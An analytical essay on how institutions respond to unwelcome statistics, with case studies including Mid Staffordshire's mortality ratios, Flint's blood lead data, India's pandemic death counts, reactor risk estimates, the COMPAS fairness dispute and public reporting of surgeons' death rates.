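The authority commissioned a study from Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed of the University of Birmingham, who concluded in June 2008 that the ratio was "not fit for purpose". They mainly criticised the formula for assuming that a recorded fact about a patient carries the same risk at every hospital. If one hospital records heart disease in every patient who has it and another records it only in the worst cases, the same code stands for different risks, and adjusting for it can make the comparison less fair. The two researchers had already criticised such comparisons in 2004, three years before the authority needed a critique.

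The inquiry accepted that the research team was independent and blamed the authority for what it had asked the team to do. Most of the study examined the formula. The part about care was small and never finished, partly because the team could not recruit nurses to collect data. At Mid Staffordshire, that part covered two conditions with ratios of only 109 and 113, and none of the conditions with the highest ratios.

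The study examined George Eliot Hospital, which had the region's highest ratio, more closely. Reviewers read the notes of 231 patients who had died despite having low-risk conditions. They found problems that may have contributed to the death in 69 cases and problems that caused it in another seven. Nobody can say whether these numbers were unusual without a similar review at a hospital with a low ratio, but any manager would want to know about the problems. When the authority's board received the study, one member said it should comfort patients.

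By then the Healthcare Commission had been investigating Mid Staffordshire for three months, partly because of further alerts about deaths from particular conditions. The head of the National Health Service later told the inquiry that poor care had been endemic in the emergency department and on certain wards.

The inquiry concluded that high ratios had provoked "defensive attempts to discredit the information". It accepted that the authority sincerely wanted to understand the ratio, but doubted that the authority would have worked so hard on a less damaging figure. It compared the authority to the owner of a nuclear plant who hears of a possible radiation leak and questions the informant before inspecting the plant.

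Neither body, therefore, scrutinised good and bad news equally, and the trust's use of the crude rate is among the clearest failures in these records. They were little better at checking the danger, since they had the case notes but mostly read them for other purposes. The private papers are less damning. In January 2008 Rashmi Shukla, a senior doctor at the authority, emailed her chief executive that coding errors alone could not explain the high ratios. Three months earlier, according to minutes, a colleague had told another regulator that there were no concerns about quality at the trust, though he later doubted that he had put it that way. Shukla's email shows that the authority had an open question about the ratios, but it does not show that the authority secretly believed the care was bad.

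### Did the trust manipulate its codes?

Mid Staffordshire's ratio fell from 113 in 2007/08 to 92 in 2008/09. Jarman suspected that the trust had changed its coding to achieve this. He showed that it had become much less likely to record certain conditions as a patient's main diagnosis, and that the ratios for those conditions had fallen steeply:

| Condition | Fall in use as main diagnosis | Ratio before | Ratio after |
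|---|---|---|---|
| Broken hip | 69.8% | 259 | 93 |
| Rectal cancer | 62.5% | 136 | 20 |
| Other fractures | 31.7% | 135 | 33 |
| Acute bronchitis | 18.0% | 96 | 24 |
| Urinary infection | 13.3% | 62 | 6 |

Coders used the diagnosis of urinary infection only 13% less often, but the ratio fell by 90%. It could fall that much only if the coders had mostly reclassified patients who died, or if far fewer patients were dying. The first is quite possible, because from February 2008 the trust's coding manager personally coded every patient who had died. She said she did this out of respect for them. Jarman conceded that recoding only the dead could distort the ratio. The coding manager also had a medical reason for the change in hip fractures, because a patient who comes in with a broken hip may then spend weeks in hospital with pneumonia. Staff trying to improve the trust's worst figures would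 also have had little reason to recode urinary infections, where the ratio was already far below average.

Jarman attributed most of the improvement to palliative care codes. The trust and two others nearby had sharply increased their use of these codes in 2008, after the Healthcare Commission announced its investigation, although the national guidance had changed a year earlier. Walsall, one of the other two trusts, explained that its coders had misread an instruction.

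The totals do not fit Jarman's explanation very well. Recorded deaths at Mid Staffordshire fell from 946 to 818, while expected deaths rose from 836 to 888. If expected deaths had stayed at 836, the ratio would still have fallen to 98, so the rise accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement. Better care may explain some of the rest, and so may coding changes that moved deaths out of the 56 groups or stopped counting people as patients if they were dead on arrival.

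The inquiry found that the evidence did not show dishonest manipulation and thought a sophisticated plan to deceive was unlikely, but it could not rule out gaming. It therefore recommended that a bad ratio always prompt a review of care, and that a good ratio be treated as little reassurance unless somebody independent has audited the codes.

### Blood lead in Flint

In Flint, Michigan, officials disputed much simpler statistics. In 2014 the city, then under state financial control, switched its water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money. The treated river water drew lead out of old pipes. According to Planet Detroit, state health officials were still calling the water safe when doctors began to report high levels of lead in children's blood.

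In September 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, announced that the proportion of young children with elevated blood lead had roughly doubled since the city switched its water source. State officials replied that their own data showed only the usual seasonal rise. Children's blood lead does tend to rise in summer, but Hanna-Attisha had controlled for this by comparing the same months of 2013 and 2015. About a week later the state's health department re-examined its records and confirmed her finding. Federal researchers also concluded in 2016 that lead exposure had increased, according to TurnTo23's *Lead levels higher in Flint kids after water switch*.

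The timing of the officials' objection counts against them, because they objected as soon as the figure embarrassed them and had accepted reassuring data with less care. But they did check the danger and reversed themselves within days, which neither NASA nor TEPCO managed. This may be partly because the state had the same blood tests and could repeat a simple count, so there was little to dispute about the method.

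Emails that later became public show that an epidemiologist in the health department noticed the problem two months before Hanna-Attisha spoke. She found that unusually many Flint children had tested high in the summer of 2014 and thought this deserved investigation. Her colleagues attributed the high results to the season. The department had a warning that it did not pass on to the public, but the colleagues may have believed their explanation.

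Michigan's courts never determined what officials believed. Ganun and Collins (2026) explain in *Michigan AG releases Flint water crisis report* that a state Supreme Court ruling ended the criminal cases against the former governor and eight other people. The victims' civil claims led to a $600 million settlement, which pays for the harm without establishing who knew about it. WXYZ's *Michigan AG Dana Nessel releases final report on Flint water crisis* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest in the state's history.

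### The misconduct charges against Herbert Needleman

Michigan's officials disputed a doctor's result, but critics of Herbert Needleman, a professor of psychiatry and paediatrics at the University of Pittsburgh, went further and questioned his honesty. In 1979 he had measured the lead in children's baby teeth and found that apparently healthy children with more lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests. The study helped bring about stricter federal standards for children's lead exposure, according to Education Week (1994).

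In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, complained to federal officials that Needleman had left out children and chosen his variables in ways that exaggerated the effect. *On Being a Whistleblower* (Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson, 1993) presents the complaint as a scientist's duty. Needleman compared it to a witch trial in the title of his paper *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (Needleman, 1992).

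Ernhart and Scarr had seen Needleman's data while preparing to testify for companies that the US government was suing over lead waste in Utah. The companies stood to gain if his study lost credibility. But Ernhart had published criticisms of the study years before the lawsuit, and in 1983 a panel at the Environmental Protection Agency had faulted both his study and one of hers. The lawsuit therefore did not prompt her scientific objections, although the charge of misconduct came only after it began.

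A university team investigated Needleman in 1992, and he sued the university and the National Institutes of Health, which had requested the inquiry. Meanwhile, Joel Schwartz, a scientist at the Environmental Protection Agency, reanalysed the data with the 100 excluded children put back in and thought Needleman's conclusions still held, according to Education Week (1992). Schwartz was a prominent researcher on lead himself, so he was not a neutral judge, but many later studies of other children also linked lead to lower IQ.

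The federal Office of Research Integrity ended its own investigation in 1994, finding errors in Needleman's published descriptions of his work but no misconduct. His critics had been right that he described his methods inaccurately. They also claimed that the inaccuracies had produced his result, but no one has shown this.

Needleman's being cleared does not prove that his accusers acted in bad faith, because about 70% of the cases that the Office of Research Integrity had closed ended without a finding of misconduct. No document shows that Ernhart or Scarr privately thought Needleman was right, and they may have been entirely sincere. A company that wants to discredit a number can hire a critic who already doubts it.

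The accusation was also a slow and damaging way to find out whether lead harms children. Schwartz addressed that question directly by reanalyzing the data, and outside analysts later did the same for the Six Cities study of air pollution. The investigation took three years, and Goodman reports in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* that Needleman said he had "no original ideas" while it was pending. Whatever the accusers intended, other researchers could see that an unwelcome result might disrupt their own work.

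### India's deaths in the pandemic

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times. In May 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that there were 14.9 million worldwide in 2020 and 2021 (*14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020*, 2022). It estimated that 4.7 million of these were in India. The Vibes' *India health ministry slams WHO's Covid-19 death toll report* gives the range for India as 3.3 to 6.5 million, against an official count of 481,000 Covid-19 deaths.

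In February 2022, India's National Statistical Office (2022) urged the WHO not to release its excess mortality estimates for 2020 until it had addressed member states' concerns. On the day the WHO published the estimates, India's health ministry issued a long rebuttal, *Excess Mortality Estimates by WHO* (Press Information Bureau, 2022).

Some of India's objections to the WHO's estimates of COVID-19 deaths were fair. The WHO had data for only 17 Indian states, taken from websites and media reports. But India's health ministry also attacked a model that used temperature and test results to predict deaths. In IndiaSpend's *India's Objections To WHO COVID-19 Mortality Estimates Are Misleading, Experts Say*, a WHO official said that such models were needed only for countries without monthly death data, and that journalists had obtained those data for India.

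The ministry preferred India's own death registrations, which it had published for 2020 two days earlier. Officials had registered 8,115,882 deaths that year, and the ministry claimed that this was 99.9% of all deaths. It based that percentage on its estimate of 8,120,268 total deaths, down from its estimate of 8,301,769 for 2019. By the government's estimates, about 180,000 fewer Indians died in the first year of the pandemic than in the year before.

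The totals came from an annual sample survey. *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India’s Covid-19 Tragedy?* (Gupta and Banaji, 2025) explains that the survey's field workers could not interview people during the 2020 lockdown and probably missed deaths. The ministry had criticised the WHO for building one estimate on another, but its own claim also rested on an estimate, which was less plausible than the WHO's.

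The worst wave came in 2021, and the government did not publish that year's registrations until May 2025. They showed 10.2 million deaths, compared with 7.6 million in 2019. Across 2020 and 2021 there were about 3 million more registrations than there would have been at the 2019 rate. Since officials miss some deaths, Gupta and Banaji divide by the proportion they register:

$$\text{excess deaths} = \frac{\text{excess registrations}}{\text{proportion of deaths registered}}$$

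If 92% of deaths were registered, as the government survey reports, the result is 3.3 million. A different official survey, which asks families directly whether they registered a death, puts the share at 71.6%. That raises the result to 4.3 million, close to the WHO's estimate. Gupta and Banaji prefer the second figure, but they had published a similar estimate in 2022, so they had an interest in being proved right.

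The method's weakness is that the proportion of deaths registered may have changed. Registrations had grown by about 490,000 in 2018 and 690,000 in 2019, partly because officials were recording a larger share of deaths. If registrations had kept growing at the average of those two rates, only about 1.3 million of those in 2020 and 2021 would count as excess. That would still be more than two and a half times the official Covid toll, without counting any unregistered deaths.

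Gupta and Banaji doubt that registration improved during such disruption, and their state figures support them. In Gujarat, officials were registering about 91% of deaths before the pandemic, so perfect registration would have raised registrations by only about 10%, but they rose by an average of 35%.

The government's own figures show that its Covid toll was far too low. If officials registered 92% of deaths in 2019, about 8.3 million people died that year. In 2021 they registered 10.2 million. Even if they missed nobody in 2021, that is 1.9 million more deaths than in 2019, nearly four times the official Covid toll for 2020 and 2021 combined. Population growth and late registration may explain some of the increase, and not all of these people died of Covid, but the ministry had called the claim that deaths were many times the reported figure "totally removed from reality".

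India's objections were consistent over time, since officials had also disputed earlier estimates in the journals Science and the Lancet, but all of these estimates were adverse. In June 2022 researchers at Imperial College London calculated that vaccines had prevented 4.2 million deaths in India. The Wire's *Disbursal of Claims Under PMJJBY Rose by 438% In FY22* points out that the government had not rejected this favourable result, even though the researchers relied on the kind of excess-death estimates it had rejected. The government's silence does not show that it endorsed the result, but the ministry's objections to the method would have applied equally.

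The best way to check how deadly Covid had been in India was to publish the death registrations for 2021. *Making Sense of Covid-19 Mortality Estimates for India* (Banaji, 2022) called for the government to release data that could settle the matter, but the government took three more years to do so. In the Indian Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Final Tally of Covid Deaths in the Country* (2024), a minister was still citing the 2020 registrations to argue against the WHO.

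The pandemic delayed much official work, so the late publication does not prove concealment. India has held no inquiry that could obtain the ministry's internal papers, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew in 2022 what the 2021 registrations would show.

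## Independent reanalyses of disputed numbers

Critics of the Indian government's figures had to wait three years for the records needed to test them. When outsiders get the records behind a disputed number, they can recalculate it and see whether the objections change the result. The four disputes here ended in different ways, and they are too few and too famous to show how often critics of a measurement are right.

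### Air pollution in six American cities

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and his colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. They found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other personal differences. They linked the gap to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. An American Cancer Society study of about 552,000 people then found a 17% difference.

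Scientists criticised the Six Cities study almost at once, but the dispute became fierce in 1997, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used it and a second study to justify new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle manufacturers jointly fund, to organise a reanalysis with full access to the records. The institute published the *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* in 2000.

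The institute excluded anyone affiliated with the two studies from the panel that supervised the work, but appointed two scientists who had published criticisms of this research. The panel chose a Canadian team from 13 applicants. Auditors compared 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the researchers' files. In the Six Cities data, a programming error had dropped about 1% of participants' observation time, with the greatest loss in two of the cleaner cities. In the Cancer Society's data, programming errors had left out more than 5,000 women's deaths. Correcting the errors barely changed either result. Using the original methods, the team got 28% instead of 26% for the first study and 18% instead of 17% for the second.

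The team then tested the critics' objections. Some suspected that smoking or a sedentary life explained the deaths, but the results barely changed when the team added physical activity and let smoking habits change over time. Others had complained that the studies ignored changes in pollution. Allowing for these in the Six Cities data reduced the excess from 31% to 16% in one statistical model. In the Cancer Society's data, the link with fine particles weakened when the team added sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. With some of these adjustments, the link was no longer statistically significant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible, which corrected the earlier findings but did little to clear industries that emitted both.

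Dockery and the other original researchers called the reanalysis a substantial contribution but complained that it sometimes seemed "an attempt to bludgeon the data until they succumbed". They asked what anyone could infer from adding 20 city-level variables one after another. This worry is fair, because if each of 20 irrelevant variables independently has a 5% chance of appearing to matter, the chance that at least one will is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The original researchers left it to society to judge whether the reanalysis had been worth its cost of about $1 million.

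It did not end the dispute. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that Congress and the EPA later scrutinised the study for relying on "secret science", because the health records were still confidential. But new evidence has mostly supported the original finding. *Reduction in Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality* followed the same participants for another eight years, as the air became cleaner, and found that the risk of death fell where pollution fell. Permanent differences between the cities cannot easily explain that. RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects* (2022) describes a later study of 68.5 million older Americans, which found higher risks even below the US limits.

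### A reassuring estimate of reactor accidents

The best-known official estimate of nuclear risk was reassuring, but it fared worse under reanalysis than the alarming Six Cities result, which mostly held up. The US Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972 to help it advise Congress on a law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. According to the accompanying press release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion a year.

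The analysts used probabilistic risk assessment, which NASA had tried and dropped. They started from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the chances along each path. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance, its chance is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three systems, the accident is about a hundred times more likely, and the analysts will miss this unless they think of the fire. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several systems that should have been independent, and the staff had to improvise to save the reactor.

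After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to express misgivings about the study, the commission appointed seven reviewers, including a scientist from the electricity industry's research institute. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty, though they could not say by how much. The study's weak treatment of shared causes of failure, such as fire, probably made the risk look too small. But it also gave operators little credit for improvising and used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation, which made the risk look too large.

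Some of the statistics were wrong. At Browns Ferry, four valves had failed after five and a half hours, and the study calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. It treated the failures as random, but the valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

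They nevertheless judged the general method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. They were harsher about the study's Executive Summary, which they found "soothing". The summary compared the immediate deaths from a reactor accident with deaths from other causes, and left out people who would die of cancer years later. Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the study's staff to label these figures "early fatalities", but the staff never did.

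In January 1979 the commission accepted the criticism. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). By contrast, the industry research institute's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that any optimism in the study amounted to less than a factor of four, and that the study was probably too pessimistic. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought the study's director, Norman Rasmussen, agreed with the reviewers about the uncertainty.

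Ten weeks after the commission's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors had run for less than 1,000 reactor-years in total, so the chance of a melt by then was under 5% if the estimate was right. One accident cannot prove that the estimate was too low, and this one released little radiation, which fits the study's claim that most core melts would kill few people. But the study had also identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the accident involved both. After the plant's steam generators lost their supply of water, a relief valve opened and stuck open, which let coolant escape from the reactor, and the operators made the loss worse. The commission had publicised the study's reassuring estimate of total risk,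 but, as Lewis and colleagues had complained, its research and rules did not adequately reflect the importance of small leaks and human error.

The comforting number in the Reactor Safety Study did receive scrutiny. The study's staff received more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) shows that even the regulator's own experts had reservations about the method. The staff then evaded some of the better criticisms. One reviewer told Lewis's group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his company had found in the draft were still in the final version, although the breakdown he gave does not clearly add up to 34. Most of the experts best able to check the work were employed in the reactor industry, where, as the group put it, "there were surely some inhibitions". A comforting number may therefore attract plenty of criticism,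 but the people who could press that criticism most effectively have the least reason to do so.

### The survey of deaths in Iraq

Burnham, Lafta and colleagues (2006) estimated in *The Lancet* how many people had died because of the American-led invasion of Iraq. Their interviewers visited clusters of neighbouring homes, covering about 12,800 people, and asked each household who had died since January 2002. They found 5.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year before the invasion of March 2003 and 13.3 afterwards. Applied to the whole population, the difference came to about 655,000 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 393,000 to 943,000. The estimate was up to 12 times as high as other counts, but most of those relied on deaths that hospitals, officials or journalists had reported, and so were bound to miss many.

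President George W. Bush said the report was not credible, and Iraqi officials also rejected such high figures. Pacific Standard's *Counting the Dead Freighted with Controversy, Part 2* quotes a complaint from a letter to *The Lancet* that the same politicians had applauded studies with identical methods. If the complaint was right, they did not scrutinize the studies equally.

However, the survey had serious problems that the politicians could not have known about when they dismissed it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research investigated Gilbert Burnham, the lead author, for eight months after one of its members complained. In February 2009 it announced that he had repeatedly refused to disclose basic facts about the survey, according to MediaPost's *Group finds researcher violated ethics code*. His employer, Johns Hopkins University, replied that neither he nor its school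 of public health belonged to the association.

Later that month the school itself disciplined Burnham. Interviewers had collected participants' full names, which the survey's approved plan did not allow and which could have endangered people in a war. Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009) reports that the school barred him from leading research on human subjects for five years but stood by his results.

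Neither ruling shows that the estimate was wrong. Recording names did not change how many people died, and the Los Angeles Times (2009) noted that the association did not flatly reject the findings. But others have little reason to trust a number if the researcher will not explain how he got it. Harvard's researchers had also refused to publish their data, but they let an outside team examine it.

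A survey of more than 9,000 households by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization provides better evidence. They estimated in 2008 that about 151,000 people had died violently by June 2006, while Burnham's team had estimated about 601,000. Iraq's government was not neutral, and some families may have hidden killings from its interviewers, but these problems seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Burnham's estimate was probably much too high. The lower counts were probably too low, since 151,000 is nearly three times the lowest of them. Bush may have been right to doubt the 655,000 figure, but he gave no good reason at the time.

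### Two valid answers about a reoffending score

Better data would have helped settle the argument about Iraq, but it could not have settled the dispute that began in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the score was biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk.

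Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied with a different comparison from the same data. Among defendants with a high-risk rating, about the same share of black and white people went on to reoffend, so the rating meant the same thing for both. Both calculations were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any such score:

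$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of $N$ people, the score correctly rates $pN(1-FNR)$ reoffenders as high risk. For each of them, it wrongly rates $(1-PPV)/PPV$ other people as high risk. Dividing the number of wrong ratings by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

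Suppose that $PPV$ is 0.6 and $FNR$ is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 40% of group B does:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 | 160 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 40% | 27% |

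Northpointe's comparison shows no difference between the groups, and ProPublica's shows a large one. The developer could give group B the same 40% false positive rate by wrongly rating 80 more of its members high risk. But then only half of the people rated high risk in group B would reoffend, against 60% in group A, and group B could complain that the rating exaggerated its danger. Or the developer could keep the 60% and equalise the false positive rates by also rating more of group B's reoffenders high risk, but the score would then miss only 10% of them, against 40% in group A. Some difference of this kind will remain unless the base rates are equal or the score produces no false positives. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

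The choice of measure therefore largely decides who has to answer for the disparity. If courts should worry most about people wrongly labelled dangerous, Northpointe must defend its score, and judges must defend using it. If a rating only has to mean the same risk for everyone, Northpointe has done its job, and the disparity comes from the difference in base rates. Responsibility then moves to the defendants, to the conditions they live in, or to the police. The data include only crimes that come to official attention, so if officers are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

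Northpointe preferred the measure that cleared its product, but educational and psychological testers already accepted a closely related standard. Some critics also argued that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low. Chouldechova tried the higher cutoff they suggested and still found a large difference in error rates, so their objection did not answer ProPublica's criticism.

She argues that fairness is a social and ethical question, and how a court uses the score can help to answer it. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would never have reoffended serve an average of 1.6 months more than their counterparts in group B, which is a strong reason to care about false positives. If the rating instead gets someone a place in a support programme, the people wrongly rated lower risk have the stronger complaint.

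### What a reanalysis can settle

Reanalysis works best when critics say what they think went wrong. Analysts could test the suspicion that smoking explained the Six Cities deaths, but they had nothing to check in Bush's remark about Iraq. An institution that wants to be believed when it disputes a number can therefore name the error it suspects and agree beforehand on what would prove that suspicion wrong.

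A reanalysis cannot supply missing evidence. Lewis and colleagues showed that the reactor study claimed too much precision, but they had no better estimate. A reanalysis also cannot show why people objected to the original study. A power company that attacks a study to avoid paying for filters may also sincerely believe the study is wrong, and may turn out to be right about sulphur dioxide.

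## Surveys and statistical studies of organisations under measurement

Disputes famous enough to prompt an inquiry or a reanalysis are unusual, and studying only those makes resistance look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 institutions each receive an accurate warning, and 100 of them dismiss it. Disaster then strikes ten of the 100 that dismissed the warning (10%) and nine of the 900 that acted on it (1%). Investigators who study only those 19 institutions will find that more than half dismissed a warning, although only 10% of all the institutions did.

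Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a whole industry, including the organisations where nothing went wrong. They can also compare organisations that score badly on a measurement with those that score well. If people object mainly because they fear blame, those in organisations that score badly should object more. But researchers rarely see private emails, so they have to infer motives from patterns in the data.

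### What hospital leaders and heart doctors thought

In 1986 the US Health Care Financing Administration, which ran the Medicare insurance programme for older people, began publishing hospitals' death rates. Berwick and Wald (1990) asked the leaders of a national sample of hospitals with high, average and low mortality what they thought of the data, and 195 hospitals (78%) replied. Of these leaders, 54% rated the data's accuracy "poor", the lowest rating on the scale. 70% gave the same rating to its usefulness to their own hospital, and 85% to its usefulness to consumers.

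Leaders of hospitals with low death rates disliked the data too. They had no blame to avoid that year, though some may have worried about the next. They may have been right about the data, since the government calculated the rates from hospitals' brief summaries of each stay. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, consider such summaries especially prone to noise and bias. Or the leaders may have wanted to keep their discretion, like the Victorian actuaries in Porter's history.

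Later evidence suggests that data quality and self-interest both matter. Hospital leaders surveyed in New York and California thought better of their states' reports than of the early federal ones. New York's report, which used detailed clinical data, received the higher rating. But leaders of high-mortality hospitals were especially critical, even though they understood little about the methods. Self-interest may be easier to see once a measurement is good enough that people with no stake in it accept it.

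Attitudes may also have softened over time. In 2012, for *Attitudes of hospital leaders toward publicly reported measures of health care quality* (2014), Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 630 American hospitals, divided equally between those performing better than expected, as expected and worse than expected. Healthcare Dive reports that about 75% of respondents agreed that publishing quality measures encourages improvement. *Performance data caution* (Colyer, 2014) reports that some respondents still called the measures meaningless, and that 380 hospitals replied. The views of the other 40% are unknown, and the 1990 survey asked different questions, so the two surveys can't show how far opinion moved.

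People's opinions of a measurement are also a poor guide to how they respond to it. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed cardiologists and heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which had begun to publish a guide to death rates for coronary bypass surgery. The doctors thought the guide had little credibility, and it hardly affected which surgeons they recommended. Yet 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

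Doctors who dislike a guide have a reason to say it harms patients, so these survey answers need checking against patient outcomes. The cardiologists' answers are more persuasive than the surgeons' because the guide did not grade cardiologists.

### Whether surgeons avoided the sickest patients

Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to look for signs that surgeons were turning away sicker patients. New York had published each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery since December 1990 and each surgeon's since 1992, and Pennsylvania had published both since November 1992. If surgeons were turning away sicker patients, those who had bypass surgery in the two states should have become healthier. But this could also have happened if surgeons everywhere became more confident about operating earlier in the disease, or if older people in the two states became healthier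 in general.

The researchers therefore made two comparisons. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, and they compared bypass patients with people who had had heart attacks. A surgeon can decline to perform a bypass, but a heart attack is an emergency and the nearest hospital has to take the patient, so publishing death rates should not change who is in the heart attack group. As a measure of how ill people had been, the researchers used the cost of their hospital care in the year before treatment. It changed as follows between 1990 and 1994:

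| | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All states except New York and Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

The prior health of heart attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere, but that of bypass patients improved noticeably in the two states that published death rates. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that publication reduced bypass patients' prior illness by 3.7% to 5.3%.

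They then examined all heart attack patients, including those who did not have surgery. The share who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%. There was weaker evidence that deaths rose. Publication also seems to have helped match patients to hospitals, since teaching hospitals took on more of the severely ill. But the researchers concluded that it did more harm than good, at least at first.

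The size of the harm is a little puzzling, because the main estimates show that sicker patients had bypasses about as often as before. They did have fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a small balloon, and they waited longer for treatment. The researchers think hospitals had become more cautious about any invasive procedure for such patients. The study covers only two states over four years at most, so other changes there at the same time could have distorted the result.

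A Duke University team that studied New York had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that the team found no evidence of reduced access to bypass surgery there, and that results had "improved markedly". Dranove and colleagues could reproduce the improvement by looking only at people who had had a bypass. Among these patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point in the two states, relative to the rest of the country. They argue that the death rate fell because surgeons were choosing healthier patients.

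A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. A surgeon has 80 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die, so she expects 3.6 deaths among the 100. She then turns away ten of the high-risk patients, who each have a 15% chance of dying without surgery. Her own expected death rate falls from 3.6% to 2.9% (2.6 deaths among 90 patients), but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 4.1. A state can prevent this by adjusting the published rate for how ill the patients were, but only if its records include everything the surgeon can see.

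This argument does not entirely settle the dispute. Dranove and colleagues estimated one average effect for New York and Pennsylvania together, so the harm might have been mostly in Pennsylvania, where Schneider and Epstein's doctors worked. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, which covers New York from 1991 to 1999, finds that hospitals with poor results lost some of their healthier patients to competitors and then improved. Some of that improvement was probably chance, since one unusually bad year can put a hospital at the bottom of a table. But a hospital that loses its healthier patients can't be improving its figures by avoiding sick ones. Some New York hospitals may have got better at surgery while surgeons elsewhere in the state became more selective about which patients they operated on.

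### Banks that ran short of capital

A large bank can change how its risk is measured, as JPMorgan did before the London Whale losses. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether other banks understate their risks when short of capital, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

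All of these reports gave value-at-risk at 99% confidence, so a loss larger than the reported figure, called an exception, should occur on one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports its risk accurately should average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. This is true however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk. Frequent exceptions are therefore a sign that a bank is understating its risk, whether on purpose or by mistake.

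To separate the two, the researchers estimated

$$\text{Exceptions}_{i,t+1} = \beta \ln\left(\frac{\text{equity}}{\text{assets}}\right)_{i,t} + \lambda_i + \delta_t + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

for bank $i$ in quarter $t$. The term $\lambda_i$ allows for banks that are always bad at modelling, and $\delta_t$ for quarters when markets surprised everyone. What remains is whether a bank has more exceptions than usual after its own capital has fallen. It does. When the capital measure was one standard deviation lower, banks had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The effect was larger at banks that did more trading, and after a bank's share price had dropped, when raising new capital is hardest.

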